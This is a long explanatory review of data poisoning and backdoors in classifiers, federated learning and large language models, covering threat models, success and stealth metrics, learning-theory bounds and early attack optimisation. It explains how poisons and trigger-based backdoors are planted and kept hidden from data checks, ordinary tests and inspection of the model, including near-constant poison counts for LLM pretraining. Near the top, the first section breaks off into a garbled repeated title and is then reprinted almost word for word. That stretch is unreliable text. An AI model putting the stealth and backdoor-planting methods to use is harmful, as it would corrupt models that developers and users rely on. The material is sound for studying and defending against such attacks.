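# Data poisoning of deep-learning, federated and large language models: the evidence on susceptibility and stealth

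## What data poisoning is and how its success and stealth are measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, using many examples, such as photographs of road signs labelled "stop" or "speed limit". Anyone who can add or alter examples can influence how the finished model behaves without direct access to the model. The first known attacks, on a detector of computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008, targeted small and simple systems. Today's largest models have many billions of parameters, and their makers take much of the training data from the public web, where strangers can post content. A large and somewhat disorganized literature examines how far the early attacks carry over to these models, and whether size makes a poison easier to plant or easier to find.

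Unlike most other attacks, poisoning happens before a model is finished. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), contrasts it with evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph until the model misclassifies it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a language model produce what its makers trained it to refuse, usually leave the model unchanged too. But *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists among jailbreaks some attacks that retrain a model on a small amount of poisoned data.

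### What the attacker is after

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers a classifier's overall accuracy. For example, an attacker could add enough stop signs labelled "speed limit" to a road-sign classifier's training data to shift the boundary between the two classes, so that the classifier misreads ordinary stop signs. Security researchers also call this an availability attack because it makes the system useless to its users.

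A targeted attack changes the model's output on specific inputs that the attacker chose in advance and does not modify when the model is used. For example, the model might classify one camera's photograph of the stop sign at one junction as "speed limit" but classify every other stop sign correctly.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, a word or a circumstance. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and label them all "speed limit". The classifier learns to associate the sticker with that label, and then misreads any stop sign with such a sticker.

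The names vary from paper to paper. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025)

The last sentence above is garbled, so here is the whole section again from its heading. This version replaces the partial text.

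## What data poisoning is and how its success and stealth are measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. A training program sets the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, by working through many examples, such as photographs of road signs that people have labelled "stop" or "speed limit". Anyone who can add or alter examples can influence how the finished model behaves without directly changing the model. The first known attacks, on a detector of computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008, targeted small, simple systems. Today's largest models have many billions of parameters, and their makers take much of the training data from the public web, where strangers can post material. Researchers have produced a large and somewhat untidy literature on how far the early attacks carry over to these models, and whether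 size makes a poison easier to plant or easier to find.

Poisoning happens before a model is finished, unlike most other attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts it with evasion, in which the attacker changes an input rather than the model, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph until the model misreads it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a language model produces what its makers trained it to refuse, usually leave the model unchanged too. The categories overlap slightly, since *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes among jailbreaks some attacks that retrain a model on a small amount of poisoned data.

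### What the attacker is after

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. For example, an attacker might add enough stop signs labelled "speed limit" to a road-sign classifier's training data to shift the boundary between the two classes, so that the classifier misreads ordinary stop signs. Security researchers also call this an availability attack, because it makes the system useless to the people who rely on it.

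A targeted attack changes a model's output on specific inputs that the attacker chooses in advance and does not alter later. For example, the model might classify one camera's photograph of the stop sign at a particular junction as a speed limit sign, but still classify every other stop sign correctly.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, a word or a circumstance. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and label them all "speed limit". The classifier learns to associate the sticker with that label, and afterwards misclassifies any stop sign with such a sticker.

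Papers use the term "targeted attack" differently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) separates backdoors from targeted attacks, while *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts them as one kind of targeted attack, so a "targeted" success rate in one paper may be a backdoor result in another. Papers also differ somewhat on what a backdoor requires. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use. That is true when the trigger is a sticker, but less true of language models, for which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that occur by themselves, such as a date after a certain cutoff.

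A careful check of the training pictures would reveal the mislabelled signs above, but probably not a clean-label poison, whose label looks correct to a person. In one version, the attacker takes a picture of a real speed-limit sign, keeps its label, and changes the pixels very slightly so that the network's internal representation of it lies close to that of the stop sign under attack. Training then tends to put both on the "speed limit" side of the boundary. It is realistic to assume that an attacker can't control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware collections, where anybody can submit a file but antivirus tools supply the label.

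Keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder. Fendley and colleagues cite an attack that reached 90% success with 0.145% of the dataset poisoned when the labels could be false, but needed 1.5% when they had to be correct. Text adds to the difficulty, because a change as small as inserting "no" can make a correct label wrong.

### What the attacker controls

Two papers can report the same success but assume very different attackers. Some attackers can alter some of the training examples but not their labels, while others can change the labels too. In federated learning, where many clients compute updates on their own data and a server combines them, an attacker who runs a client can send the server any update, including one that honest training would never produce. If the victim outsources training, an attacker who runs it can change the learning procedure and return the resulting model.

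Only tampering with examples or labels is data poisoning in the strict sense. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for the forged update and the rigged training run. Fendley and colleagues make a similar distinction and note that many researchers use "poisoning" for both. A federated client can do either. If it poisons its own data and then computes its update honestly, that is data poisoning.

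The distinction matters for BadNets, the best-known attack in the field, which Gu and co-workers introduced in 2017. Although the attack works by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels, Cinà and colleagues place it under outsourced training because Gu's group imagined a dishonest contractor in charge of the whole process. A success rate from that setting is probably best read as an upper limit for an attacker who can only upload images.

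What the attacker knows matters as well as what they can access. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings, while a black-box attacker knows almost none of this. Attackers in between often build a stand-in model, craft the poison against it and hope that the poison transfers, meaning that it still works when the victim trains a different model on it. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on data poisoning avoid this difficulty by assuming that the attacker knows how the victim will train.

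### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is performance on inputs without a trigger. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples or documents, and the poison rate is poisoned data as a share of all training data.

Suppose a training set holds 60,000 images, and an attacker has added the yellow sticker and a false label to 600 of them. The poison count is 600, and the poison rate, counted in examples, is 1%. A tester then puts the sticker on 1,000 new images and the model misclassifies 930 of them, so the attack success rate is 93%. On ordinary images the model's accuracy is 94.8%, compared with 95.0% for a model trained on the untouched data. On a test of 10,000 ordinary images, that difference is 20 extra mistakes, which is about the size of the sampling error (0.2 percentage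 points), so someone who checked only the accuracy would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

The 93% needs a closer look, though. Fendley and colleagues write the success rate as an average,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y) \in T} F(y, M(x)),$$

where T is the set of triggered test inputs, M(x) is the model's output on input x, y is the true label, and F scores each output between 0 (failure) and 1 (success). Everything depends on F. If any wrong answer counts, then a clean model with 95% accuracy would already "succeed" on about 50 of the 1,000 images with no attack at all. If only the attacker's chosen label counts, and 900 of the 930 errors carry that label, the rate drops to 90%.

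These measures suit backdoors best. For an indiscriminate attack, the fall in clean accuracy is the measure of success. A targeted attack on a single photograph either succeeds or fails on each trained model, so experimenters have to repeat it on many targets to get a meaningful success rate.

Language models need further measures because their output is text and success can be partial. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger and measured success by the rise in perplexity, which increases as text becomes less predictable. In other experiments they also recorded near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself. Low near-trigger accuracy makes a backdoor easier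 to discover by accident, because similar inputs also activate it.

If the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the poisoning rate falls as the dataset grows. For example, 600 poisoned images are 1% of a dataset of 60,000 but only 0.01% of a dataset of 6 million. For text, the rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens (the words and word pieces that language models process), because documents differ in length. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

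### Three senses of stealth

Fendley and colleagues observe that some authors call an attack "stealthy" when the poison is hard to detect, and others only when there is little of it. It is clearer to define stealth by what a defender inspects. An attack has data stealth if the poison passes inspection of the data, behavioural stealth if the model passes ordinary tests, and model stealth if inspecting the model's internals reveals no sign of the poisoning.

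The sticker attack has behavioural stealth but not data stealth. It barely changes the model's accuracy, but anyone who opens the right folder will see 600 stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits. A dishonest contractor needs behavioural stealth because the customer can test the returned model on held-back data, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that an attack on accuracy would fail at that point. Data stealth hardly matters in this case because the customer never sees the training data.

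Faint noise added to correctly labelled pictures can produce the opposite combination. A person looking through the pictures finds nothing wrong, but if the noise ruins the network's accuracy, the first ordinary test exposes the damage. Crude label-flipping can be detected either way, since the false labels are visible in the data and accuracy drops. It may still have model stealth, because it plants no hidden trigger for a tool searching the network to find.

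A backdoor can pass both the data check and the accuracy test and still leave traces inside the model. In 2018 Tran and co-workers described one such trace, the spectral signature. They recorded a network's internal activity on many examples and found that the poisoned ones stood out along a single direction of variation. More poison tends to make this kind of detection easier, so Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between an attack's success and its detectability.

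### The models

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes, it separates them with one flat boundary, and training adjusts the same set of weights to fit every example, poisoned or not.

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an email has more than three links, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. An ensemble combines many models, often trees. In a random forest, the trees learn from different random samples of the data and vote on the answer. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

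Convolutional networks pass small filters across an image in successive layers, with early layers responding to edges and later ones to shapes. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to combine information from all of them in every layer. It has fewer built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels and usually needs more data to perform well. Most of the backdoor defences that Vassilev and colleagues review assume a convolutional network and a trigger that never changes.

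A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Pretraining is its first, long training on broad data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Poisoned data can enter at any of these stages.

Federated learning is a way of training that can be used with any of these model families. Participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send only updates to a server. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking the training data for poison.

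### Capacity and two rival expectations

A model's capacity is the range of functions it can fit. Papers often use parameter count as a proxy because it is easy to look up, but it can mislead. A stack of linear layers with no nonlinearity between them can have a hundred million weights and still produce only a flat decision boundary. The rule "answer yes when sin(ωx) is positive" has one adjustable number, ω, yet it can reproduce any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points on a line.

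Regularisation techniques discourage a model from fitting every quirk of its data, for example by penalising large weights or ending training early. Two copies of the same network may therefore differ considerably in how readily they learn 600 unusual images if they are regularised differently.

Memorisation capacity is the number of arbitrary examples, even randomly labelled ones, that a model can learn by rote. Vassilev and colleagues cite Zhang and others on neural networks' ability to memorise randomly selected datasets, and Feldman's result that near-optimal accuracy on new data can require memorising training labels. This makes defence harder, because a rare honest example and a poisoned one can both be exceptions to the general pattern, and a method that suppresses one may suppress the other. Memorisation capacity probably matters more for targeted attacks than for backdoors such as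 the sticker attack, which repeats one simple rule 600 times and so takes little memory to learn.

Larger models might be more susceptible to poisoning because they have the capacity to learn the poison alongside the intended task. A small model may have to distort its decision boundary to fit the poison, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. On the other hand, larger models might be less susceptible because developers train them on more data, so a fixed amount of poison makes up a smaller share of it. Souly and colleagues counter that larger models can learn from fewer examples, an argument that does not depend on spare capacity. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger language models were more susceptible on average, though Google's Gemma-2 family was probably an exception.

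Experiments can separate these expectations only if they vary model size and data size independently. If capacity matters most, the 600 stickered images should have a stronger effect on a network of 100 million parameters than on one of 1 million when both train on the same 60,000 pictures. If dilution matters most, the effect of those 600 images should weaken when the larger network trains on 6 million pictures.

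## Proofs about model capacity and poisoning

A proof can cover every learner or every attack of a given kind, which experiments cannot. But it holds only in the mathematical setting it assumes, and most of these settings are much simpler than a neural network. The oldest result in this area has little to do with capacity, but it sets a limit for models of any size.

### A limit for every learner

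Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked with a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner receives random examples of an unknown rule and must, with high probability, produce a hypothesis whose error is below a chosen level $\varepsilon$. It has to manage this for any rule in a given class and any distribution of examples. In the malicious version, each example has a probability $\beta$ of coming from an adversary, who may supply any input at all, has unlimited computing power, and knows the rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can succeed unless

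$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the adversary's share has to stay below about 9.1% of the examples.

The proof uses two situations that look identical to the learner. Two candidate rules agree that input v is positive and input x is negative, but rule 1 makes u positive and w negative, while rule 2 does the opposite. Honest positive examples are v with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the disputed input that the true rule makes positive with probability $\varepsilon$. Honest negative examples are x with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other disputed input with probability $\varepsilon$. When rule 1 is true, the adversary inserts w among the positives and u among the negatives. When rule 2 is true, the adversary does the reverse.

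With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1/11$, honest copies of u make up $(10/11) \times 0.1 = 1/11$ of the positives under rule 1, and false copies of w make up another 1/11. Under rule 2, the copies of w are honest and those of u are false, but the frequencies are the same. The learner therefore receives the same stream of examples under both rules, and whichever rule it chooses, its error will be at least $\varepsilon$ in one of the two cases.

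The argument holds for any learner, from a small decision tree to a transformer with a trillion parameters, even with unlimited data, because no computation can tell apart two identical streams. It requires only that the class contain two rules that disagree in this way, which almost any useful class does.

The damage depends more on the errors being malicious than on how many there are. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this limit with random label errors, which many algorithms can overcome at any rate below one half if they have enough data.

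Near the limit, a learner with more capacity does need more data to withstand the same share of poison. The usual theoretical measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, a learner whose class has VC dimension $d$ needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $\Delta$ is how far the rate of malicious errors is below the limit.

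Capacity has a more direct effect on learners that see only positive examples. Kearns and Li showed that the tolerable rate for these learners is below $\varepsilon/(d-1)$ if they must succeed with high enough probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a VC dimension of 11, this bound is 1% instead of 9.1%.

These results concern overall error, so they describe indiscriminate attacks. They don't apply to an attack that leaves the model's behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged, which may need far less poison.

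### Room for a backdoor

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies backdoors. It assumes that some function in the model's class labels every ordinary input correctly, and that the learner picks the function with the fewest errors on the training set. It also assumes that the trigger leaves an input's true label unchanged, as a sticker does on a stop sign.

Their "memorisation capacity" counts only what a model can memorise on top of its task, so it is narrower than the number of examples the model can learn by rote. Given $k$ separate sets of inputs that don't occur in ordinary data, there are $2^k$ ways to assign each set one of two labels. The model class can memorise $k$ irrelevant sets if, for some such collection of sets and every assignment, it contains a function that gives those labels and still agrees with the true rule on ordinary data with probability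 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest such $k$. It depends on the data and the true rule as well as the model, and it never exceeds the VC dimension.

A linear model with an unused dimension is the simplest case. Suppose that a spam filter adds up three weighted features. The first two vary among ordinary emails, but the third counts a nonsense word that never occurs in them, so it is always zero. The correct score is $x_1 - x_2$, where a positive score means "not spam", and ordinary scores lie between −5 and 5. An attacker inserts the nonsense word once into each of a batch of spam emails and labels them "not spam". The filter can fit them all with the score

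$$x_1 - x_2 + 10x_3.$$

Ordinary emails have $x_3 = 0$, so their scores don't change. Any email that contains the word once scores at least 5 and gets through. The backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on clean emails, even though the model is linear and has three weights.

If the data occupy $s$ of a linear model's $d$ dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least $d - s$, and the attacker can plant that many different triggers at once. When $d$ is much larger than $s$, a randomly chosen direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions the data occupy.

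Manoj and Blum proved that a capacity of at least 1, counted over the inputs that permitted triggers can produce, is enough for a backdoor attack to succeed, and that a capacity of 0 rules one out. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives both theorems in the same form. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is of the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}},$$

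where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula. If a certain number of poisoned emails is enough against a hundred thousand clean ones, it is also enough against a billion. That counts against dilution as a defence, at least for this kind of learner, and it fits the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues later found in pretraining.

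Bigger models are not always more exposed, for two reasons. First, the VC dimension is in the numerator of the formula, so a richer class may have more room for backdoors but also need more examples to learn one. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and the true minimum may be much lower. Second, a model with any number of weights can have zero memorisation capacity. Manoj and Blum's example is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin and whose data fill a solid convex region. Any tilt of the boundary mislabels some ordinary inputs, which leaves no room for a backdoor. A filter with a million weights could in principle be safe in this way, even though the three-weight filter above is not.

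However, data that fill the whole space don't protect every kind of model. If a function on a line may change sign 10 times but the true rule needs only 2 changes, 8 changes are spare. Each pair of spare changes is enough to isolate a single point and relabel it, so the capacity is at least 4.

Regularisation can reveal poisoning. Suppose that every clean example lies at least a certain distance from the decision boundary, and the trigger moves an input by no more than that distance. Manoj and Blum show that if training limits the size of the weights and requires a margin between the examples and the boundary, then with enough clean and poisoned examples no permitted classifier fits the training set perfectly. In the spam filter, these constraints would rule out the weight of 10. The remaining training error is a warning that something is wrong with the data, whereas a less constrained model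 would have fitted the poison without this error.

### Filtering and robust training

A defender could remove the poisoned examples before training, or train on all the data in a way that makes triggers ineffective. Manoj and Blum found that, under certain conditions, a method for either task yields a method for the other.

Robust training here counts an example as an error whenever any permitted trigger would make the model misclassify it. To do this, the learner must know which triggers are permitted, and no permitted trigger may change an input's true label. The training set must contain enough clean examples, the class of robust losses must have a finite VC dimension, and the target error must be at most 10%.

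If at most a third of the examples are poisoned, a filter leads to a robust classifier as long as it keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which low robust error is achievable. Conversely, if at most a sixth of the data is poisoned, a robust learner can serve as a filter, but it must withstand twice the actual share of outliers. The paper attributes this factor of two to a limitation of its analysis.

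The equivalence is about how many examples each task needs. For the two tasks to be equally manageable computationally, the learner must also be able to minimise the robust error efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers but may be intractable in other cases. A weaker guarantee is that the learner either obtains a robust classifier or rejects the training set as corrupt. In a small trial on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the robust training error rose with the share of poison, as this guarantee would suggest.

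Knowing the permitted triggers seems to be the hardest condition to meet. A defender can specify the set of triggers for faint additive noise, but it is much less clear what the set would be for a language model, where a trigger could be a topic or a date.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Manoj and Blum's attack works against a learner that fits every example it receives. A more cautious learner might do better. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) asked how much poison the best possible defence could tolerate. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples the best learner needs to predict a given test input reliably. They conjectured that with $N$ training examples, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. Their attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them.

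For instance, suppose 500 clean photographs are enough to learn to classify a certain road sign, and the training set has 50,000. The lethal dose is then about 50,000/500 = 100 examples, or 0.2% of the set. With 5 million photographs it would be about 10,000, which is still 0.2%. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor, so the real dose in the first case could be 30 or 300. The dose also differs between test inputs, since some signs are harder to learn.

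Intuitively, a random sample of 500 photographs from the poisoned set would contain about one that is poisoned. If learning the task takes at least 500 photographs, no subset large enough to learn from can be relied on to be clean.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three artificial tasks. In the first, the learner has to discover a one-to-one matching between $k$ inputs and $k$ labels. In the second, the labels of $m$ inputs are unrelated to each other, so the learner can only memorise them. For both tasks, the proof covers learners that treat labels symmetrically, meaning that swapping two labels in the relevant training data also swaps them in the predictions. This excludes trivial learners, such as one that always answers "cat".

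The third task is to separate classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds of equal width. The proof covers learners that, on clean datasets of any size, give the right answer more often than chance and no wrong answer more often than chance. It uses a construction related to Kearns and Li's, in which the attacker shifts the data slightly so that they look like a different but equally legitimate set of clouds. The result remains a conjecture for neural networks trained on photographs or text.

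Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence Levine and Feizi introduced in an earlier paper, comes within a constant factor of the proposed limit if it uses the most data-efficient learner. It splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote, so each poisoned example can affect only one model. Suppose there are 100 parts of about 500 photographs each, and 80 models vote for the right sign while 20 vote for another. Changing one model's vote narrows the gap of 60 by at most 2, so no attacker can overturn the result by inserting or removing 29 examples.

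More data-efficient models allow the training set to be split into more, smaller parts. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding stronger data augmentation (automatic variations of the training images) to the individual models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the models reached the old accuracy with half the data, and the number of poisons the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled. On a set of German road signs, that number more than tripled. These experiments support the claim that data efficiency strengthens defences, but they can't show that no better defence exists.

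The conjecture complicates Souly and colleagues' point that larger models can learn from fewer examples. A smaller $n$ raises the lethal dose, so the property that may make a large model more susceptible could also make it easier to protect. Both can be true because a single model that fits all its data also learns the poison faster, while voting confines each poisoned example to one part of the data. Applying the vote to a large language model would have another drawback, since each of the hundred models would learn from only a hundredth of the text.

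### How harm grows with the poison rate

None of these results describes how gradually performance declines below the limit. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied this decline for clean performance, but not whether any backdoor works. They measured harm as the relative increase in a language model's perplexity on clean text over that of a clean model of the same design.

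Under smooth conditions, the harm should grow as the square of the poison rate, which they prove and which a one-parameter model illustrates. Suppose that the clean loss is $\theta^2$, so the best value of $\theta$ is 0, and the poison's loss is $(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. With poison rate $p$, training minimises

$$(1-p)\,\theta^2 + p\,(\theta-1)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $\theta = p$. The clean loss there is $p^2$. Poison moves the parameter in proportion to $p$, but the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small movement does very little harm. One percent poison adds 0.0001 to the loss and two percent adds 0.0004. The general proof requires losses that are smooth in a strong sense (analytic) and a clean optimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction.

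In their training runs, the harm roughly followed a power law, $C p^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$, rather than the square law. They trained language models in the style of OLMo, an openly released family, on web text with poisoned chat exchanges inserted at random positions. The poisoned replies were gibberish in one set of runs and French translations of English text in another. They used higher poison rates, counted in tokens, than most work on backdoors because they aimed to measure general damage.

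Halder and colleagues used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to explain how a fractional exponent can arise (they set the penalty to zero for the main result). In their model, each example carries information about only one of many dimensions, and its strength is heavy-tailed. The probability that the strength exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a few extremely strong examples carry much of the signal. The learner clips everything above a threshold $\tau$. A low threshold discards real signal, but a high one gives the poison more influence because the attacker shifts the false labels by an amount proportional to $\tau$.

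If the ratio of dimensions to samples stays fixed while the poison rate shrinks, each dimension has only a few clean examples. A poisoned example that lands on one of them causes an error of about $\tau$, or $\tau^2$ once squared, and the share of dimensions affected is proportional to $p$. Leaving out constants, the total harm is

$$\tau^{-q} + p\,\tau^2.$$

The best threshold balances the two terms at $\tau = p^{-1/(q+2)}$, which gives harm proportional to $p^{q/(q+2)}$.

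When data are ample, every dimension has many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison's effect averages out to about $p\tau$ everywhere, and the harm is the square of a sum,

$$\left(\tau^{-(q-1)} + p\,\tau\right)^2.$$

Balancing the terms now gives $\tau = p^{-1/q}$ and harm proportional to $p^{2-2/q}$. The table shows both exponents for two values of $q$, and how much the harm falls when the poison rate falls by a factor of 100.

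| Tail parameter | Exponent, fixed ratio | Harm falls by a factor of | Exponent, ample data | Harm falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2 | 1/2 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| q = 4 | 2/3 | about 22 | 3/2 | 1,000 |

Under the square law, the harm would fall by a factor of 10,000. Simulations of the regression model agreed with both exponents and showed a gradual change from one to the other as the ratio varied.

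The ratio of dimensions to samples is a simple measure of capacity relative to data, so this proof is one of the few that directly address spare capacity and dilution together. Reducing the poison rate helps much more when there are many samples per dimension, except for very heavy tails ($q$ below about 1.24), where it helps more when there are few. A developer who enlarges the model and the dataset together might keep the ratio fixed and get the weaker benefit.

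### Model size in the training runs

On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $a$ and an intercept that depends on $C$. Halder and colleagues found that the slope and intercept drifted during training, and that both increased with model size at the end of the training budget they set for each size.

When slope and intercept rise together, whether the larger model is harmed more can depend on the poison rate. Suppose a small model's harm is $p$ and a large model's is $2p^{1.3}$, where $p$ is the poison rate. Their harm is about equal at a poison rate of 10%. Above that rate the large model is harmed more, but at 1% its harm is only about half the small model's.

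The paper's text refers to four model sizes, but its table lists five, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The table gives the largest model a training budget of 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the stated formula yields. If that model did train for twice as long, training time could explain some of the apparent effect of size. Each poisoned model also processed the same number of tokens as its clean twin, so it saw slightly less clean text, which probably adds some harm in direct proportion to $p$.

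Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the regression model and these runs is a hypothesis. They suggest that stopping training after a finite time acts like clipping. The model learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned, while poison gradually builds up in those flat directions. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters suggested the heavy-tailed distribution of flatness that their argument depends on.

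However, the argument has a gap. In their approximate formula, harm at any given training length is a sum of terms in $p$ and $p^2$. A truly fractional power appears only if training gets longer as $p$ gets smaller, but the experiments compare different poison rates at the same training length. The authors assume that their runs are near the length at which the terms balance. A sum of $p$ and $p^2$ may also simply look like a power between 1 and 2 over a limited range of poison rates. The authors warn that the law may not extend to very small poison rates, so it would be risky to apply it to an attack with a few hundred documents.

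### Distance from real networks

Positive guarantees carry over to practice more easily than impossibility results do, because both assume a worst-case attacker. A defence that works against such an attacker, as the partition vote does, will also work against a weaker one. Impossibility results may overstate what a real attacker can do. In Kearns and Li's proof, the adversary knows the learner's internal state, and the theorist can choose an awkward distribution of examples. Someone who posts poisoned pages on the web has neither advantage and might need a larger share of the data to do the same damage.

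The learners are also idealised. Manoj and Blum's learner finds a function with the fewest training errors, however strange that function is. Real training adjusts the parameters in small steps, tends to find some solutions before others and often stops early. A network could therefore have the capacity to represent a backdoor that ordinary training would not find from a few examples.

The quantities in the theorems are also hard to measure. Computing the memorisation capacity of an image classifier would require knowing exactly which images can occur naturally and then searching all the functions the network can represent. The VC dimension is an upper bound on this capacity, but for a large network it is probably too large to be informative. The $n$ in the Lethal Dose Conjecture depends on the best learner that could exist, but experiments can only measure the best one so far. Parameter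 count alone does not predict susceptibility in any of these theorems.

Other proofs show that detecting a backdoor can be computationally intractable or even impossible. Manoj and Blum, however, showed that robust training can reveal poisoning under certain assumptions about the triggers and data. They left open how far this result holds in deep learning.

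## Attack experiments on linear models and decision trees

The proofs give little indication of how much damage an attacker can do to a particular dataset, so researchers measure it with experiments. They began with linear models because they could train them exactly and quickly, and so try many candidate poisons.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

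$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(D_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \theta).$$

The attacker picks the poison $D_p$. The learner fits parameters $\theta^{*}$ that minimise the training loss $L$ on the clean data $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and the poison together. The attacker then scores the fitted model with $W$. For an indiscriminate attack, $W$ is the model's error on clean data $D'$. For a targeted attack, $W$ covers only the chosen inputs.

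Five points are enough to show how this works. Suppose the clean data are (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and the learner fits a line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is

$$\frac{n\sum xy - \sum x \sum y}{n\sum x^2 - (\sum x)^2} = \frac{5 \cdot 30 - 10 \cdot 10}{5 \cdot 30 - 10^2} = 1.$$

If the attacker adds the point (4,0), it becomes

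$$\frac{6 \cdot 30 - 14 \cdot 10}{6 \cdot 46 - 14^2} = \frac{40}{80} = 0.5.$$

The table compares three points the attacker could add. The attacker's score is the mean squared error on the five clean points. Leverage is how far the fitted line moves at the added point's x-value when that point's y-value changes by 1.

| Added point | Leverage | Slope | Intercept | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
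| none | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.17 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
| (4, 0) | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (10, 0) | 0.87 | −0.05 | 1.84 | 2.29 |

A poisoned point in the middle of the data only shifts the fitted line down a little, while one at the edge tilts it. If the attacker may place a point as far out as x = 10, that one point out of six removes the upward trend. So the damage depends heavily on which points the attacker is allowed to add.

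Attackers compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the poison raises the score fastest, because a poisoned example with hundreds of features has too many possible values to try them all. The poison affects the score only through the fitted parameters, so attackers need to know how those parameters change when the poison changes. Linear models usually have a convex training loss, which has no misleading local minima. The derivative of the loss is zero at the minimum, and it must still be zero when the model is refitted to slightly different poison. Jagielski and colleagues use that condition to derive an exact formula for the gradient. For neural networks, the effect of the poison on the fitted parameters has to be approximated numerically.

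Although the learner's half of the problem can be solved exactly, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that the attacker's half is generally intractable to solve exactly, because the score can have many local peaks. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is safe, since a better attack may exist.

### Support vector machines and regression

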